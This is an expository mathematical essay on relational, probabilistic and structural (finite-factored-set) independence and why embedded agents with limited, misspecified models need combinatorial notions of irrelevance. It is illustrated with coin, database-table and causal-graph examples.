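# Possibilistic, probabilistic and structural independence as foundations for embedded agents

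## What does an embedded agent need independence for?

Independence is the mathematical form of irrelevance. Two quantities are independent when learning one gives no information about the other. Someone forecasting tomorrow's tide in Oslo, for example, can ignore a coin toss in Lima. Often one quantity is irrelevant to another only to someone who already knows a third. A barometer reading helps predict a storm, but it adds nothing for a forecaster who already knows the air pressure. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and many methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for telling causes from mere correlations depend on it.

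Any reasoner benefits from knowing what it can ignore. An *embedded agent*, which is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, needs this more because it has to ignore nearly everything. It may also lack the probabilities it would need to decide what to ignore by the textbook method.

### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, with no screen or controller between her and it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, and her own next action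 is part of the world she is trying to predict.

A good formal model of Alexei is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer program could carry out AIXI's own calculation, so AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers. Emmy has no such advantage over her environment, and nobody has a model of her that is nearly as good.

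Emmy's first problem is that she is too small to hold a complete model of the world. The model would have to include Emmy, and a complete model of Emmy would already fill her head. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes precise why more memory does not help. It treats the agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, much as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of black and white squares that change by a fixed local rule) can run a program. In that setting, the environment has more capacity than any agent within it, however large the agent grows.

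Other reasoners also model the embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the candidate's source code. The interviewer responds to what the candidate is disposed to do, before the candidate does anything. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes such environments as policy-dependent, meaning that rewards depend on the agent's whole pattern of behaviour, because predictors, markets or users form expectations about it and act on them. The interviewer's verdict on Monday and the guard's conduct on Friday may be closely correlated although neither influences the other, since both depend on the guard's character. An embedded agent therefore cannot assume that its choice is independent of what it does not control.

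Finally, Emmy faces logical uncertainty, meaning that she has not worked out everything that follows from what she knows. She might know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe and still be unable to compute tomorrow's weather.

### Priors, and the missing true hypothesis

In the standard Bayesian account of learning, an agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world before any evidence comes in. When evidence *e* arrives, the agent revises its probability for each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule, P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e). This raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the evidence well and lowers the probability of those that predicted it badly, but it can't give any probability to a hypothesis that wasn't on the original list.

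The usual guarantees for this procedure assume that the truth is on the list. Machine learning researchers call this assumption *realizability*, and game theorists say that the prior contains a "grain of truth". *Epistemic Traps* (2026) defines precisely when the assumption fails. An agent's class of models is misspecified if the true process lies outside the closure of the class, meaning that models in the class cannot come arbitrarily close to it.

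Demski and Garrabrant point out that a misspecified Bayesian agent still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis it has. If it gave a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1024, its total logarithmic loss over its entire future will exceed that hypothesis's by at most 10 bits. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may fail to match frequencies, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get the causal structure of its world wrong.

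A fair coin is enough to make the agent's beliefs swing. Suppose the agent's only two hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 0.6 and that it is 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Because the coin is fair, the odds wander at random, and the agent alternates forever between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

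An embedded agent's hypotheses normally leave out the true world, which is too big for the agent to consider. Similar agents make this worse. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. The agent's own behaviour can also be a problem. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. They place it in a very simple environment that echoes each action back, and prove that for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never settle on the echo. The proof needs an adversary to pick the actions, and whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence by itself is an open question.

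One repair, which Wyeth and Hutter view favorably, uses *reflective oracles* to enlarge the class of hypotheses until it includes agents like the one doing the reasoning. The agent's prior then includes the truth, but only because the construction allows the agent unlimited computation, which an embedded agent does not have.

This matters for independence because the textbook definition starts from a probability distribution. If the agent's distribution comes from a prior that leaves out the true world, the agent may misjudge what is irrelevant to what.

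### What independence buys

The philosopher Clark Glymour posed the general problem by asking, given an enormous amount of stuff and a task that needs only some of it, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?" Icard and Goodman (2015) quote him in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem* and offer a way to answer. They score a simplified model by adding the information it loses to the effort of using the variables it keeps. If the evidence the agent already has makes a variable independent of the thing in question, the agent should therefore drop the variable, because dropping it loses no information and saves effort.

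Near-independence is often enough to justify leaving a variable out of a model. In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, a reasoner infers the present air pressure from a run of sunny and cloudy days. Every earlier day carries a little information, so the full model is infinite. But when the penalty for each day included is at least the value of a fiftieth of a bit, the best model keeps at most three days, for every degree of weather persistence they tried.

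Independence reduces how many numbers an agent needs to describe a probability distribution. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values, and a full table needs a probability for each. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the last entry, so the table has 1,048,575 free numbers. If all 20 variables are independent, the agent needs only 20 numbers, the probability of "yes" for each variable, and can calculate any entry of the table by multiplying. For N such variables, *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026) gives the count as 2ᴺ − 1 for the table and N for the variables taken singly. The remaining 2ᴺ − N − 1 numbers, or 1,048,555 for 20 variables, describe only how the variables depend on one another. With 100 variables the table has about 10³⁰ entries. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network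 Representation* calls such tables unmanageable from every perspective, because they are too large for a computer to store or a human expert to fill in.

Independence is useful to an agent when it is partial, meaning that some variables are irrelevant to some others given a few more. An agent that assumed everything was independent of everything else would be wrong, and it could never learn about one thing from another.

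### Worlds, variables and supports

A *world* is one complete way things could be, at whatever level of detail the problem needs. Two coin tosses give four worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT.

A *variable* is a question with exactly one answer in each world. "How did the first coin land?" sorts the four worlds into {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. "Do the coins match?" sorts them into {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}. Mathematicians call such a division into non-overlapping groups a *partition*, and here we treat the variable as the partition itself. Garrabrant (2021) takes this view in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, so a set of worlds has one variable for each of its partitions. A set of four worlds has 15. Nothing in the set itself makes "the first coin" a more natural variable than "do the coins match?".

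A probability distribution assigns each world a probability, and its *support* is the set of value combinations with probability greater than zero. If the two coins are glued together so that they always match, HH and TT each have probability one half, and the support is {HH, TT}.

Two variables X and Y are *probabilistically independent* given a third variable Z when

P(x, y, z) · P(z) = P(x, z) · P(y, z)

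for all values x, y and z. Where P(z) is above zero, this says that somebody who knows z learns nothing about X from Y. Conditioning can destroy independence as well as create it. Two separate fair coins are independent, but for anyone who knows that they match, one coin reveals the other. The reverse happens with a bag that holds two bent coins, one landing heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it twice. The first toss is good evidence about the second until one knows which coin it is, and after that it is no evidence at all.

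When P(z) is zero, both sides of the formula are zero, so it holds whatever X and Y are. This matters to an agent reasoning about itself. Suppose that Emmy can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and already knows that she will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that the ordinary calculation of what would follow from taking it ends in zero divided by zero. Independence given that action holds trivially, so Emmy can't learn from it what the action would lead to.

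### Causal graphs and d-separation

A list of independence statements can be as unwieldy as the table it replaces. A *causal graph* packs many of them into one picture. Each variable is a point, each arrow a direct influence, and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, the computer scientist who did most to develop the method, uses a garden path as his example. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and wet pavement may be slippery. The joint probability is then a product in which each variable depends only on its direct causes:

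P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet).

With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, a full table has 63 free numbers. The product has 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 17.

*D-separation* is the rule for reading conditional independences off such a graph. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and let Z be the set of variables whose values one knows. Z blocks the path in either of two cases:

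- the path has a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path has a collider (A → B ← C), and neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. In Pearl's garden example, the season d-separates rain from sprinkler. The path through the season is blocked because the season is the known middle of a fork, and the path through the wet pavement is blocked because the wet pavement is an unobserved collider. Also learning that the pavement is slippery opens the second path, so someone who knows the season, sees slippery pavement and finds the sprinkler off will suspect rain.

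Whenever a distribution fits the graph, d-separation implies probabilistic independence, which *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) calls by its usual name, the Markov assumption. The converse does not follow from this assumption alone, so *Tensor Network Moral Graph Recovery of Discrete Probability Distributions* (2026) adds *faithfulness* to obtain a two-way correspondence. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure rather than from a numerical coincidence. A drug that raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by exactly as much by another would violate it, because the drug and blood pressure would look unrelated even though the drug acts on blood pressure by both routes.

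Another limitation of graphs, Garrabrant argues, is that Pearl's method assumes the right variables are given, when finding them is often the hard part. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, will reason carefully about the wrong things. Considering every partition instead does not fit the method well, because many partitions are functions of others ("do the coins match?" is a function of the two coins). *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache et al., 2024) shows that for such variables there is in general no graph whose d-separations are exactly the independences in the distribution.

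### Possible, probable or from separate sources

Pearl's graphs usually carry probabilities, but d-separation does not depend on them. Pearl notes that the inference from d-separation to independence is valid for any notion of independence that obeys a short list of laws, the semigraphoid axioms. This leaves open whether an agent should base its judgements of irrelevance on what is possible, on what is probable, or on which things share an underlying source.

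Relational independence is defined by what is possible. X and Y are independent given z when every x and every y that can each occur with z can also occur together with z. Structural independence is defined by sources. It treats a set of worlds as a product of separate factors, and two variables are independent when they draw on no factor in common. Both are "combinatorial" in the sense that one can check them without probabilities. Relational independence is weaker than probabilistic independence, which guarantees it within the support, because two variables can be strongly correlated while every combination of their values remains possible. Structural independence is stronger. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to probabilistic independence in every distribution that makes the factors independent of one another, not just in particular ones.

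An agent with a poor prior has reason to want either relational or structural independence. To use relational independence, it must know which combinations of values can occur, and it risks ignoring a highly informative variable. Structural independence instead requires knowing how the world divides into separate sources, and an agent that cannot hold a full model of its world may not know that either.

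## What is independence when only possibilities are known?

Suppose an agent knows which combinations of values can occur but not how likely any of them is. It can record this in a table with a column for each variable and a row for each possible combination. The table is enough to define a kind of independence.

X and Y are *relationally independent* given Z when the following holds for all values x, y and z:

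if some row contains x and z, and some row contains y and z, then some row contains x, y and z together.

Someone who already knows z then never rules out a value of x by learning y. Without a Z, the condition is that every x in the table occurs with every y.

Two separate coins pass this test because all four combinations can occur. They fail it once we condition on the coins matching, because only HH and TT remain. So conditioning can destroy relational independence as well as probabilistic independence.

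### Splitting a table in two

Database designers came to this idea in the 1970s while trying to avoid storing the same fact many times. Fagin (1977), in *Multivalued Dependencies and a New Normal Form for Relational Databases*, used the example of a company that records its employees' children and salary histories in one table. Six of its eight rows are enough here:

| Employee | Child | Salary | Year |
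|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss | Gwendolyn | $40K | 1975 |
| Gauss | Gwendolyn | $50K | 1976 |
| Gauss | Greta | $40K | 1975 |
| Gauss | Greta | $50K | 1976 |
| Pythagoras | Peter | $15K | 1975 |
| Pythagoras | Peter | $20K | 1976 |

Gauss's salary history appears twice, once for each child. The company could instead keep two smaller tables, one listing employees with their children and the other with their salaries and years. To recover the original table, it would *join* the two, pairing each of an employee's children with each of that employee's salary records. Gauss's two children and two salary records give four rows, and Pythagoras's one child and two records give two, which together are the original six rows.

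Suppose we delete the row that pairs Greta with $50K in 1976. Neither of the smaller tables changes. Greta is still listed as Gauss's child because of her 1975 row, and the 1976 salary is still in his history because of Gwendolyn's row. Joining the two tables therefore restores the deleted row, so the five-row table fails the test.

A join keeps every original row, because both halves of each row are still there to be paired, but it can also add new ones. Each added row loses information, because the joined table no longer shows that the combination was missing from the original.

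Fagin called the condition that the six-row table meets a *multivalued dependency*. Each employee's set of children is the same whichever salary and year one looks at. Fagin proved that the dependency holds exactly when the table is the join of its two parts, and *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* (2023) takes this as the definition. This is relational independence because the join contains (x, y, z) whenever one part contains (x, z) and the other contains (y, z), so it adds no rows exactly when the table already contains all those combinations.

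One can also check this by swapping children between any two rows with the same employee: both resulting rows must be in the table. Fagin called columns that pass this test "orthogonal" or "independent". Garrabrant later used "orthogonality" for structural independence, which is a different condition.

Fagin notes that Zaniolo also discovered multivalued dependencies independently, and that Delobel and Léonard had defined a related concept.

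For Fagin, a multivalued dependency is a rule that the designer sets for every table the company might store. The designer chooses it because of what the columns mean, since a person's children have nothing to do with the person's pay. Under that rule, the missing row is a mistake in the records, not evidence of a link between Greta and her father's salary. But *Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) points out that many applications now discover such rules in the data instead. An agent learning about its world often has to do the same, and then it can't be sure whether a missing row is impossible or just hasn't been seen yet.

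### When there are other columns

A multivalued dependency involves every column of the table. Given the employee column, the remaining columns must form two groups that are independent of each other. This requirement is hard for an embedded agent to meet, because it usually considers only a few of a great many variables.

An *embedded* multivalued dependency involves only some of a table's variables. To test for it, one deletes the other columns, removes duplicate rows and checks whether the smaller table can be split and rejoined. The term is unrelated to embedded agents. Relational independence between three variables in a larger table is always an embedded multivalued dependency.

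In the company's table, for example, child and year are relationally independent given the employee, because each of Gauss's children appears with both years. But year is not independent of the pair of child and salary, because Gauss's $40K salary appears only with 1975. Fagin describes salary and year as a kind of cluster, which the designer can separate from the children but cannot split.

In that example the embedded dependency follows from a full one, because a variable that is independent of a whole group is also independent of each member. Fagin showed that this is not always so, and Hannula (2023), in *Conditional independence on semiring relations*, gives a simple case with hotel prices:

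| Room | Date | Guests | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| double | 1 December | 1 | 100 |
| double | 1 December | 2 | 120 |
| double | 20 August | 1 | 120 |
| double | 20 August | 2 | 140 |
| twin | 20 August | 1 | 110 |
| twin | 20 August | 2 | 120 |

Without the price column, date and number of guests are relationally independent given the type of room. A double room is available on either date and a twin room on only one, each for one guest or two. With the price column, the table can't be split into two tables whose join recovers the original. If one table held rooms and dates and the other held rooms, guests and prices, the join would contain a double room for two on 1 December at 140, when the real price is 120.

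Adding a column to a table can't change which combinations of the old columns occur, so an agent that doesn't know about prices is still right to treat date and guests as relationally independent given the room. This is useful for an agent that will never have all the columns.

### Relevance and logic

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers arrived at the same condition while seeking a general theory of when a reasoner may ignore something. Pearl and Paz (1986) put the question in the subtitle of *Graphoids*: "When would x tell you more about y if you already know z?" A reasoner can answer it with probabilities or with a table of possible rows. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, argue that "permission to ignore" lets a reasoning system act on local information. They cite Fagin's work for what they call qualitative dependencies,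 and observe that these obey the same semigraphoid laws as probabilistic independence.

*A Logical Notion of Conditional Independence* (Darwiche, 1997) develops a version for propositional logic, where the agent has a set of sentences instead of a table. A row is now an assignment of true or false to each proposition, and it is possible if it is consistent with the sentences.

Suppose an agent in Pearl's garden knows only that rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet. If the pavement is wet, all four combinations of rain and sprinkler remain possible, including neither, since something else may have wet it. Rain and sprinkler are therefore relationally independent given wet pavement. If the agent also knows that nothing else can wet the pavement, wet pavement rules out only the combination of no rain and no sprinkler. An agent that finds the pavement wet and learns that it did not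 rain can then deduce that the sprinkler was on. Logic alone thus produces the collider effect from Pearl's causal graphs.

*Conditional independence in propositional logic* (Lang, Liberatore and Marquis, 2002) studies this condition, which it attributes to Darwiche and Pearl, along with several stricter ones. Sentences can store possibilities far more compactly than a table, which could need over a million rows for twenty propositions, but the agent then has to work out which rows are consistent with the sentences. Other versions of independence use degrees of possibility instead of a yes-or-no judgement. In *Conditional independence in possibility theory*, Fonck (1994) calls one such condition no-interactivity. The form of it that takes the smaller of two degrees reduces to relational independence when the only degrees are 0 and 1.

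### Probabilistic independence implies relational independence

Hannula writes both kinds of independence as one equation:

R(x, y, z) · R(z) = R(x, z) · R(y, z).

If R gives the probability of each combination, the equation defines probabilistic independence. It defines relational independence if R is instead 1 for a possible combination and 0 for an impossible one, and multiplication means "and". When x and y are each possible with z, the right-hand side is then 1, so the equation requires all three to be possible together.

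An agent can turn any probability distribution into a table of possibilities by replacing every positive probability with a 1. Wilson (1994), in *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability*, calls the result a consistency function. This discards the sizes of the positive probabilities, but every independence in the original distribution still holds.

To prove this, suppose that X and Y are probabilistically independent given Z, and that the support has a row containing x and z and a row containing y and z.

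1. Each of those rows has positive probability, so P(x, z) and P(y, z) are both above zero.
2. Their product is therefore above zero.
3. By independence, that product equals P(x, y, z) · P(z).
4. So P(x, y, z) cannot be zero, and the support has a row containing x, y and z.

Step 1 relies on probabilities never being negative. P(x, z) is the sum of the probabilities of all rows that contain x and z. If some of these probabilities could be negative, they might cancel to zero. Hannula proves the same step for any number system in which nonzero quantities cannot add up to zero.

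The theorem's contrapositive lets the agent prove dependence without knowing any probabilities. If x and y can each occur with z, but all three cannot occur together, then X and Y are dependent given Z under every distribution with that support. For example, no choice of positive probabilities for the five rows of the company table could make children independent of salary records given the employee.

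This only works if the agent's table matches the support exactly. Suppose two coins in fact always land heads, but the agent believes they might both land tails. Its table has the rows HH and TT, which fail the relational test. But the coins are independent under the true distribution, because both results are certain and seeing one coin therefore gives no information about the other.

### Relational independence allows strong correlation

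The converse of the theorem is false. Consider two bits with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All four pairs are possible, so the bits are relationally independent. But they are not probabilistically independent, because they match 80% of the time. Each bit by itself is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if they were probabilistically independent, each pair would have probability 0.25 and the bits would match 50% of the time.

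*Mutual information* measures how much, on average, learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are probabilistically independent. For these bits it is

0.8 · log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 · log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits,

out of a maximum of 1 bit. The two tosses from the bag of bent coins in the previous section give almost the same table, with probability 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails and 0.09 for each mixed result.

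The correlation can be much stronger. If the bits differ only once in a thousand times, they share about 0.99 bits of information, and an agent that sees one is nearly certain of the other. They are still relationally independent, because a mismatch is possible.

How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. If it has to guarantee that something can't go wrong, relational independence is enough to justify ignoring Y, because no value of Y changes whether the danger is possible. But an agent that has to bet on X could do much worse by ignoring Y.

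An agent also cannot use relational independence to separate relevant from irrelevant variables if it treats every combination of values as possible. Its table then contains every combination, so every column is relationally independent of every other, whatever else the agent knows.

### Counting rows

The converse does hold for the uniform distribution, which gives each row the same probability, provided that X, Y and Z are all the variables in the table. Under this distribution, X and Y are relationally independent given Z exactly when they are probabilistically independent given Z. Kenig and Suciu credit this result to a 1987 paper by Lee.

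One direction is the theorem already proved, since the uniform distribution has the whole table as its support. For the other, suppose the table has N rows and passes the relational test. Take a value z that occurs with m values of X and n values of Y. Because the table passes, z appears in m · n rows, one for each pair. So

- P(x, y, z) = 1/N and P(z) = mn/N;
- P(x, z) = n/N and P(y, z) = m/N.

Both sides of the independence equation are then mn/N². If x or y never occurs with z, both sides are zero.

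In the six-row company table, a random row contains Gauss with probability 4/6. It pairs him with Greta with probability 2/6, and with $50K in 1976 also with probability 2/6. The row with all three has probability 1/6, and 1/6 · 4/6 = 2/6 · 2/6, as required. After the deletion, the same calculation for Gauss, Gwendolyn and $50K in 1976 gives 1/5 · 3/5 = 3/25 on one side and 2/5 · 1/5 = 2/25 on the other, so the equality fails.

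*Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies* (2022) states Lee's result in terms of *conditional mutual information*, the information that X and Y share, on average, for someone who knows Z. The table passes when this is zero under the uniform distribution. This version has the advantage of measuring how far a table is from passing. For the five-row company table, the conditional mutual information between child and salary record is about 0.15 bits, so the table is fairly close to passing.

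The equivalence can fail when there are other columns. Kenig and Suciu give a counterexample with three columns and the five rows (a, c, e), (b, c, e), (a, d, e), (b, d, e) and (b, d, f). The first two columns are relationally independent, because a and b each occur with both c and d. But under the uniform distribution on the rows, the probability of a is 2/5, while its probability given c is 1/2. The pair (b, d) occurs with two values of the third column, so it counts twice, while the other pairs count once.

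This distortion can become arbitrarily large. If (b, d) occurred with 97 values of the third column, the table would have 100 rows. The probability of a would be 2/100, but still 1/2 given c. An agent that always treated rows as equally likely could therefore change its mind about whether two variables are probabilistically independent just by describing the rest of the world in more detail. Its judgement of relational independence would stay the same.

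Only one direction of the equivalence fails, because probabilistic independence under any distribution still implies relational independence of its support. When relational independence holds, there is always a distribution over the same rows that gives probabilistic independence, though it may not be the uniform one. The agent can give equal probability to each combination of x, y and z that occurs, then divide that probability among the rows that contain it. In Kenig and Suciu's example, each of the four pairs gets 1/4, and the two rows containing (b, d) get 1/8 each, which makes the first two columns probabilistically independent.

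X and Y are therefore relationally independent given Z exactly when *some* distribution with that support makes them probabilistically independent given Z. From the table alone, the agent has no reason to think this distribution is the true one.

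## What is structural independence, and how does it relate to the other two?

Two variables are structurally independent if they have no source in common, such as a coin toss that affects both. A table of their possible combinations doesn't show how those combinations come about. It may contain every pair of values because separate processes set the two variables, or because a single process happens to produce every pair.

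### Dividing worlds into factors

Garrabrant makes this precise with *finite factored sets*. A *factorization* of a set of worlds is a collection of variables, called factors, such that each choice of one value per factor picks out exactly one world. A variable with only one value can't be a factor. For the worlds HH, HT, TH and TT, "how did the first coin land?" and "how did the second coin land?" form a factorization, because each pair of answers picks out exactly one world.

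This definition strengthens relational independence. Every combination of factor values must occur, which makes the factors relationally independent, and no combination may occur in two worlds, so the factors together describe the world completely. A *factored set* is a set of worlds with one of its factorizations.

The four worlds have four factorizations. The first consists of the two coins. The second consists of the first coin and "do the coins match?", since knowing that the first coin landed heads and that the coins match identifies HH. The third pairs the second coin with the same question, and the fourth has a single factor with four values. Larger sets can have many more factorizations. Six worlds have 61, eight have 1,681 and twelve have more than 13 million. But multiplying together the number of values each factor has must give the number of worlds, so a set with a prime number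 of worlds has only the single-factor factorization.

An agent that picks one of these factorizations makes a claim about where the variation comes from, and its judgements of structural independence depend on that claim.

### The history of a variable

A set of factors *generates* a variable if the values of those factors always determine the variable's value. If the factors are the two coins, they together generate "do the coins match?", but neither does alone. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that generates it. The first coin's history is {first coin}, and the history of "do the coins match?" is {first coin, second coin}. A variable that has the same value in every world has an empty history.

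Garrabrant proves that a smallest set exists by showing that if two sets of factors each generate X, so does their overlap. The proof constructs new worlds by taking the values of some factors from one world and the rest from another. Suppose that C and D each generate X, and that the worlds s and t agree on every factor that C and D share.

1. Build a third world u by taking the factors in C from s and all other factors from t. This world exists because every combination of factor values occurs.
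2. Since u agrees with s on C, X has the same value in u as in s.
3. Since u also agrees with t on D, X has the same value in u as in t.
4. So X has the same value in s and t, and the factors that C and D share are enough to generate it.

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The two coins are structurally independent, but the first coin and the match are not, because the first coin is in both histories. If the agent had instead chosen the first coin and the match as its factors, those two would be structurally independent, and the second coin would depend on both.

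### What conditioning does to a history

Now suppose the agent learns that the coins match, which leaves only HH and TT. Either coin's value is then enough to fix the first coin's value. If generating a variable only meant fixing its value, {first coin} and {second coin} would each generate the first coin, but their intersection, the empty set, would not, so the first coin would have no smallest generating set. Keeping the old histories would not work either, because they have no factor in common and the coins would count as independent even though each coin's value now determines the other's.

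The splicing argument fails here because taking the first coin from HH and the second from TT gives HT, which the agent has ruled out. The definition of history therefore needs a second requirement. A set of factors J generates X given an event C if

- within C, the values of the factors in J fix the value of X; and
- C = C_J × C_rest, where C_J contains the combinations of values that the factors in J take within C, and C_rest contains those that the other factors take.

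The second requirement is the *rectangle condition*. If we plot the factors in J on one axis and the remaining factors on the other, C must fill a rectangle. Splicing any two worlds in C then gives a world in C.

When the coins match, each coin can still be heads or tails, so the rectangle would have four worlds, but C has only two. Neither coin alone meets the condition, so the smallest set that generates each coin is {first coin, second coin}. The two histories overlap, so the coins are structurally dependent given that they match, as expected.

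Other events leave the factors separate. "The first coin landed heads" contains HH and HT, which form a rectangle. Given this event, the first coin has an empty history, because its value is settled, and the second coin's history is still {second coin}. If there is a third coin, learning that the first two match does not change its history, because it can still land either way whether the first two are both heads or both tails.

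The rectangle condition is itself a form of relational independence, since it requires every combination of J's values that can occur in C to occur with every such combination of the other factors' values. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) explains why the condition is needed. If J and the other factors are probabilistically independent given C, then the combinations with positive probability given C must form a rectangle. When every world has positive probability, those combinations are exactly C, so C must be a rectangle.

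X and Y are structurally independent given a variable Z if, for every value z of Z, the history of X given z and the history of Y given z have no factor in common. These histories may vary with z.

### The fundamental theorem

A distribution *factorizes* over a factored set if it makes the factors independent, so each world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. For the two coins, P(HT) must equal P(first coin heads) · P(second coin tails), but each coin can have any bias. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are probabilistically independent given Z in *every* distribution that factorizes.

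The proof translates events into polynomials. Each value of each factor gets a symbol, here h₁ and t₁ for the first coin and h₂ and t₂ for the second. A world is the product of its symbols, and an event is the sum of its worlds. This sum is the event's *characteristic polynomial*, Q:

- Q(any result) = h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ + t₁h₂ + t₁t₂ = (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂)
- Q(match) = h₁h₂ + t₁t₂

If a distribution factorizes, replacing the symbols with probabilities gives the probability of the event. The first polynomial splits into one part for each coin. The second does not split, which reflects the link between matching coins.

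One direction of the theorem follows from splitting polynomials. Suppose X and Y have disjoint histories given z. By the rectangle condition, Q(z) is a product A · B, where A uses only symbols for the factors in X's history and B uses only symbols for the rest. Adding the condition x changes A to some A_x and leaves B alone, while adding y changes B to some B_y and leaves A alone. So

Q(x, y, z) · Q(z) = A_x B_y · A B = A_x B · A B_y = Q(x, z) · Q(y, z),

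and putting in the probabilities gives the independence equation.

The other direction starts from independence in every factorizing distribution and shows that the histories are disjoint.

1. Q(x, y, z) · Q(z) and Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) agree for all positive values of the symbols, since one can rescale any positive values into probabilities. Polynomials that agree on such a range are identical, so Q(z) divides Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) for every x and y.
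2. Split Q(z) into polynomials that cannot be split further. Each of these pieces has its own block of factors, and no factor belongs to two blocks.
3. Each piece divides Q(x, z) for every x, or Q(y, z) for every y. If it failed to divide Q(x, z) for some x and Q(y, z) for some y, it could not divide their product, because a polynomial that cannot be split behaves like a prime number.
4. If a piece divides Q(x, z) for every x, then X does not depend on that piece's block of factors, so the block lies outside X's history. Otherwise it lies outside Y's history. Either way, no factor is in both.

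Mayer proves this direction differently, by changing one factor at a time. Let P and P′ be two factorizing distributions that differ only in the probabilities of a single factor. Their average then factorizes too. If an event A about X is independent of an event B about Y under P, P′ and the average, then multiplying out the three equations and cancelling gives

(P(A) − P′(A)) · (P(B) − P′(B)) = 0.

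So changing that factor can alter the probability of A or the probability of B, but not both. The first coin and the match fail this test. Suppose the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we raise the first coin's chance of heads from 50% to 70%. The chance that the coins match rises from 50% to 54%. Both probabilities change, so the first coin and the match must be dependent in at least one of the three distributions.

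Garrabrant and colleagues show that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if they are independent given Z in some factorizing distribution and in all those sufficiently close to it. This means we don't have to check every factorizing distribution mentioned in the theorem. It also means that if X and Y are structurally dependent given Z, an arbitrarily small change in the factors' probabilities can destroy any independence between them given Z.

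### The order of strength

The fundamental theorem and the theorem of the previous section together show that structural independence implies probabilistic independence in every distribution that factorizes, and that probabilistic independence in such a distribution implies relational independence in its support.

We can also derive relational independence from structural independence without using probabilities. If x and z hold in one world, and y and z hold in another, we can construct a third world by taking the factors in X's history given z from the first and all other factors from the second. The rectangle condition ensures that z still holds in the new world. X keeps its value from the first world and Y keeps its value from the second, so x, y and z all hold in it.

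So an agent that knows only what is possible can sometimes rule out structural independence. In the five-row company table, Greta never appears with the $50K salary of 1976. If that combination is truly impossible, no division of the table into separate sources can make children and salary records structurally independent given the employee. But the table alone can't establish structural independence, because the agent could always treat the whole table as a single factor, and then any two variables that still vary would be dependent.

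The first step in the order holds only for distributions that factorize. Suppose an agent treats two coins as separate factors, but somebody has glued them together so that they always match. The coins' histories are disjoint, so the agent judges them structurally independent, even though the result of one reveals the result of the other. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the true distribution does not factorize. The agent wrongly treats one source as two, and it will keep ignoring useful evidence until it corrects this.

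### Two coins and their XOR

An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows that all three notions differ. Let X₁ and X₂ be two coins that land 0 or 1, and let their *XOR* ("exclusive or") be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Are X₁ and the XOR independent?

X₁ and the XOR of X₁ and X₂ are relationally independent whenever all four results of the two tosses are possible. Whether X₁ is 0 or 1, the XOR can be 0 or 1, depending on X₂.

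Whether they are probabilistically independent depends on the second coin. Let q be the probability that X₂ is 1. Then

- P(XOR = 1 | X₁ = 0) = q, because the coins differ when X₂ is 1;
- P(XOR = 1 | X₁ = 1) = 1 − q, because the coins differ when X₂ is 0.

These are equal only when q is exactly one half. The first coin's bias does not matter, as long as the coin can land either way. Garrabrant and colleagues try to show how fragile this independence is by giving the first coin a 51% chance of landing 0, but X₁ and the XOR stay independent unless the second coin is biased.

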